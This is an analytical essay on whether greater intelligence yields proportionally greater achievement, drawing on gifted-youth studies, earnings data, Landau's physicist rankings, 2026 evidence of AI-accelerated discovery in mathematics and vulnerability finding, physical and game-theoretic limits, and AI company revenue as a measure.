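Even as tests of pattern-finding, the hardest questions can be rather arbitrary. One that no model solved has a difficulty of 303 bits and begins red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71. The colours follow the order of the balls in snooker. For each number, the rule multiplies the term's position by the ball's value, squares the result, adds up its digits, adds the position, reverses the digits and halves the answer if it is even. A mind that could find this rule from 60 terms would be remarkably good at spotting hidden patterns, but bits alone don't measure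 how much better it would be at designing a drug or running a company.

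## How much more can a more intelligent mind achieve?

People mostly care about intelligence because of what it achieves, and achievements are often easier to measure than intelligence. But even for the same minds, achievements and test scores can follow curves of different shapes. In the table, each generation gains 20 points on some test. One column assumes that every 20-point gain doubles what a mind achieves, and the other assumes that it closes half the remaining gap to a ceiling of 2.

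| Generation | Test score | Achievement, if it doubles | Achievement, if it approaches a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 120 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 140 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 160 | 8 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 180 | 16 | 1.94 |

With the same linear rise in scores, one column grows exponentially, while the other almost stops growing after a few generations. People already have different scores, so researchers can check which column fits them better.

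### Differences within the top 1%

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the study's researchers planned to follow more than 5,000 people for 50 years. They found most of the participants by giving the SAT, an American university entrance test, to seventh graders, who are about 12. The SAT was hard enough to separate these children, nearly all of whom would have got top marks on a test meant for their age.

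In Nautilus, Hsu describes a comparison of people who were all in the top 1% of ability. By middle age, people in the top fifth of this group were six times as likely as those in the bottom fifth to have a patent. They were 18 times as likely to have a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and almost eight times as likely to have tenure in those fields at a leading research university.

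The review *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* finds no apparent threshold above which ability stops mattering, and reports that the findings within the top 1% also hold in random samples. It says gifted students can earn doctorates, publications, patents and tenure at two to eight times the rate of the general population. Those rates are hard to reconcile with an 18-fold difference within the top 1%, unless the two sources count different kinds of doctorate.

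These results count against the popular idea that differences in IQ stop mattering above about 120. They don't show that achievement grows exponentially, because a straight line would fit two data points equally well. How steeply achievement rises with IQ is also uncertain, because it depends on the IQ gap between the top and bottom fifths. In a representative sample of the top 1%, the top fifth would average an IQ of about 148, which is 12 points above the bottom fifth. Hsu puts the cutoff for the top fifth at one person in 10,000, which implies an average of about 159 and a gap of 24 points. A sixfold difference in patents means a doubling every 4.6 points with the smaller gap and every 9.3 points with the larger one. If these rates continued, a generation that gained 20 points would be about 20 times as likely to hold patents at the faster rate and 4.5 times as likely at the slower one.

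Neither rate could continue for long, because a person's chance of holding a patent can't exceed 100%. The number of patents per person has no such limit, but the comparison doesn't measure that.

These figures also don't isolate the effect of ability. A child who does very well on the SAT at 12 may also be unusually keen on mathematics, and the score itself can help the child get into special courses and better universities. The problem is worse in *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research*, which estimates that about half of American leaders are in the top 1% of ability. It infers their ability from the average test scores at the universities they attended, so it can't separate the effect of intelligence from that of the contacts and reputation a famous university provides.

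### Top earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), by the sociologists Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol, compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Better-paid men generally had higher scores, but above about €60,000 a year, average scores levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

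The study averages ability at each level of pay, whereas a growth curve needs average pay at each level of ability, so the result doesn't show that extra ability stops raising pay. Suppose 900 people have an IQ of 100 and 100 people have an IQ of 130. In the first group, 90 people are well paid and another nine are rich. In the second, 50 are well paid and another five are rich. The well-paid and the rich then both have an average IQ of about 111, so ability appears to reach a plateau, even though someone with an IQ of 130 is five times as likely to be rich as someone with an IQ of 100.

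The plateau suggests that something other than ability, such as luck or family background, determines which well-paid people become rich. Pay is also a poor measure of what very able people achieve, since many choose research over better-paid work.

### Landau's physicists and winner-take-all contests

The Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought achievement in his field was extremely unequal. Hsu recounts that Landau ranked theorists from 1 (highest) to 5, with those in each class having ten times the impact of those in the next. He put Heisenberg, Bohr and Dirac in class 1, Einstein at 0.5 and himself at 2.5, later promoting himself to 2. With that revision, Einstein had about 32 times Landau's impact and about 32,000 times that of a physicist in class 5.

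Landau ranked these physicists' impact by his own judgement and had no separate measure of their ability. His scale illustrates how much more the best scientists might achieve, but we can't infer from it whether Einstein was 32 times as intelligent as Landau or only slightly more intelligent.

A modest advantage at every stage of the work can add up to a large one. Suppose a discovery takes eight steps, including choosing a good question, finding a method and noticing mistakes. Someone who is 25% more likely to succeed at each step will finish about six times as many discoveries, because 1.25^8 is about 6.

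Contests exaggerate differences further. A sprinter who is always 1% faster than the rest wins every race and all the prize money. In science, the first person to prove a theorem gets the credit. Their record then looks far better than the runner-up's, even if the world would have had the theorem a month later without them.

Raising one child's ability might greatly improve that child's chance of tenure at a leading university, but raising every child's ability by the same amount wouldn't create more posts. The number of patents is less fixed, since a more intelligent generation could invent more things, though inventors also compete with each other for patents. A forecaster who multiplies a generation's output by the advantage that able individuals have today will therefore probably overestimate what a more able generation would achieve.

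### Has AI sped up discovery?

AI lets researchers observe a large change in ability within a few years. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for a change in the rate of public discoveries, using January 2026 as a possible turning point. The clearest acceleration was in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit.

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, by the date shown | Marked as involving AI, 2026 |
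|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

Greater ability is only one possible cause. METR notes that people may have spent far more on searching, and that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in AI usage credits for finding and fixing flaws. Progress also looks smaller when measured by how many flaws are exploited. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities grew by 45% over the previous six months, but the number known to have been exploited grew by only 10%. Part of that gap may close, because attackers often take months to exploit a flaw.

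METR found no clear acceleration in seven long records of progress in optimisation, such as compressing text or training a small image classifier faster. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year from better software since 2013, and was still doing so in 2026. METR calls the lack of acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle", since AI had set new records on several other optimisation problems. AI companies might be keeping their best discoveries secret, or the problems METR examined might have little room left for improvement.

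METR found that mathematics had probably accelerated, but the evidence was weak because AI had helped solve only three problems from the famous lists METR checked. The evidence soon became much stronger. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of 4,000 it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

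### Ability, speed, copies and money

A model could solve more problems by reasoning better, reasoning faster, running more copies or using a larger budget. OpenAI's release gives some idea of how much each contributed. According to Leech and colleagues, an average result took about three hours of computing on an ordinary ChatGPT Pro service, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. A person thinking in words at the speed of speech would need between two weeks and a working year to produce that much text. Mathematicians had spent far longer than that on many of these problems, so speed alone probably doesn't explain the results. The model may have reasoned better, or known more of the relevant mathematics than any one person.

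Money is an unlikely explanation too, because Leech and colleagues put the cost of each result at roughly $100 to $1,000, not counting failed attempts. If every failed attempt also took three hours, OpenAI spent about 32 hours of computing for each problem with a result, which is still cheap. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on and failed to solve. Running many copies at once explains how OpenAI could try 4,000 problems within weeks, but not why a single attempt succeeded where experts had failed.

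This is good evidence that greater ability can bring very large returns, at least in mathematics, but weaker evidence that those returns will keep growing. Mathematicians have already solved most of the problems they could, so the famous ones that remain are either just beyond human reach or far beyond it. An AI that becomes slightly better than people may solve everything in the first group within months. The number of problems solved each month then jumps, even if the AI's ability rises steadily, as it did on the ECI, and falls again once only the much harder problems remain.

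Knowing which problems the model failed to solve would help to test this, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI hasn't released that information. Giving several generations of models the same problems and the same budget would be even more useful, because it would show how much each gain in ability adds.

Ordinary research changed less, at least at first. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined arXiv preprints up to June. Mathematical papers had no fewer errors in their theorems than in 2022, and papers in general didn't contain more results. Authors were producing more, but mostly by working in larger teams.

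Measurements of productivity are harder to interpret. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 20% longer on their tasks when they used AI. METR started a larger trial that August but considers the results unreliable because many programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI (METR, 2026). Those who refused probably benefit most from AI, so the trial is likely to understate AI's effect.

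Companies' own figures can overstate the progress due to AI. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI, and METR's *Notes* summarise Thomas Kwa's argument that this implies productivity more than doubled. Progress grows less than the amount of code because programmers write the most valuable code first and AI makes it easier to write the rest.

All of these measurements compare work with AI to work without it, so they reflect the model's speed and price as well as its ability. METR has piloted a better design for studying ability, in which participants had eight hours of their own time to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Any difference between the two groups would come mainly from the models.

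### Limits on what intelligence can do

Even a perfect mind would face limits, and each kind of limit bends the curve of achievement differently.

The time experiments take can limit how much a more intelligent mind achieves. Suppose a disease has 16 plausible treatments, only one of them works, and each trial takes a year. Someone testing them one after another might need 16 years. A better theorist who can rule out half of the candidates needs at most eight, and further improvements reduce this to four, two and one. Greater ability can therefore speed up discovery by at most a factor of 16 until someone finds a quicker way to run a trial. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that physics is partly protected from AI because only experiments can decide between equally consistent theories. But a cleverer physicist can also get more from old data. Astronomers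 had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory when Einstein explained why.

In a chaotic system such as the weather, measurement errors grow exponentially, so each doubling of accuracy extends a forecast by only the same fixed amount of time. If errors double every two days, measurements a million times as accurate extend a forecast by only 40 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may be even less predictable, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. If the first halving of the error added four days to a forecast and each later halving added half as much as the one before, the total gain would always be less than eight days. A more intelligent mind could still prepare for several kinds of weather, or learn to influence the weather.

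In some games, performance rises with intelligence only up to a fixed level. A careful child can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses, and no superintelligence can beat that child. Nobody can win more than a third of rounds, on average, against an opponent who plays rock, paper, scissors at random. Real conflicts are less constrained, because a clever player may be able to change the rules, win over the opponent or play a different game.

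A more intelligent mind can't improve on a solution that is already optimal. For example, finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million takes at most 20 comparisons if one keeps checking the middle of the remaining names, and no method that relies on comparisons can guarantee fewer. Progress also stops when a fixed list of open problems runs out. If a list had 90 problems and AI solved 30 every six months, none would be left after a year and a half, and the number of new solutions would drop to zero however capable the AI was. New questions could replace the old ones, but Defector's essay raises the concern that good conjectures are a limited resource, which mathematicians renew by struggling with existing problems.

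Physics limits how much computing a given amount of power can support. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. If each calculation erased 100 bits, a computer using the brain's 20 watts could do about 7 × 10^19 calculations a second, or 7,000 times Kurzweil's lower estimate for a human brain. A 100-megawatt data centre could do five million times more than that computer. Computing power could therefore grow a great deal before reaching this limit, which engineers might partly avoid by erasing fewer bits. But if intelligence rises only with the logarithm of computing power, the gain in intelligence would be much smaller, because the brain and that data centre are only between ten and eleven tenfold steps apart.

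### Why the ceiling may be far above us

Human intelligence is unlikely to be near the highest level possible. The brain had to evolve to run on about 20 watts and fit through the birth canal, and its signals travel at about a millionth of the speed of light. Evolution also stopped at a level sufficient for our ancestors to survive and have children, and people began doing advanced mathematics only recently.

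How close people are to the best possible performance depends on the task. They learned to play noughts and crosses perfectly long ago, but chess programs are now about 700 Elo points above the best human rating. Mathematicians were evidently well below the limit in their own field, since a few hours of computing solved problems they had worked on for decades. Most valuable work combines many tasks with different limits, so improvement would slow gradually as one task after another reached its limit.

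A ceiling also doesn't prevent explosive growth below it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an equation for singular growth may describe progress well over many orders of magnitude before a limit takes effect. Such an equation would probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential one, but not necessarily at a lower level of capability.

### Economic value as the vertical axis

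Given these difficulties, some forecasters prefer to track economic value instead of intelligence. Economic value has a true zero and is measured in the same unit for people and machines. It also weights different abilities by what buyers will pay for them, so forecasters don't have to decide how much a gain in mathematics is worth relative to one in writing.

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) examines the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 covered. Todd attributes this apparent faster-than-exponential growth to Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold.

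Suppose one company has revenue of $90 million that grows 3.5-fold every year, while another has revenue of $10 million that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. If the second company could keep growing tenfold, the total's growth would eventually approach tenfold a year.

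Revenue also misses achievements that nobody pays for, or that become useful only much later. OpenAI's October results were one of the largest advances in the history of mathematics, but they would add almost nothing to a revenue curve. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of them, though he expects some would eventually have practical value if mathematicians came to understand the ideas behind them.

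Prices depend on competition as well as ability. Todd thinks AI companies probably charge less than their products are worth, because free models compete with them. Suppose an AI does work for which people charge $100 an hour, and competition pushes its price down from $100 to $1. If customers buy the same amount, revenue falls by 99%, even though the AI is as capable as before. Revenue can also rise without a gain in ability, when more customers adopt the same model or the company runs more copies of it.

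Economic value is therefore a reasonable axis for measuring how quickly AI is changing the economy. To measure ability more closely, a forecaster could compare what customers pay for the same number of hours of work from a better and a worse model. Even that price difference would shrink as soon as a competitor released an equally good model.
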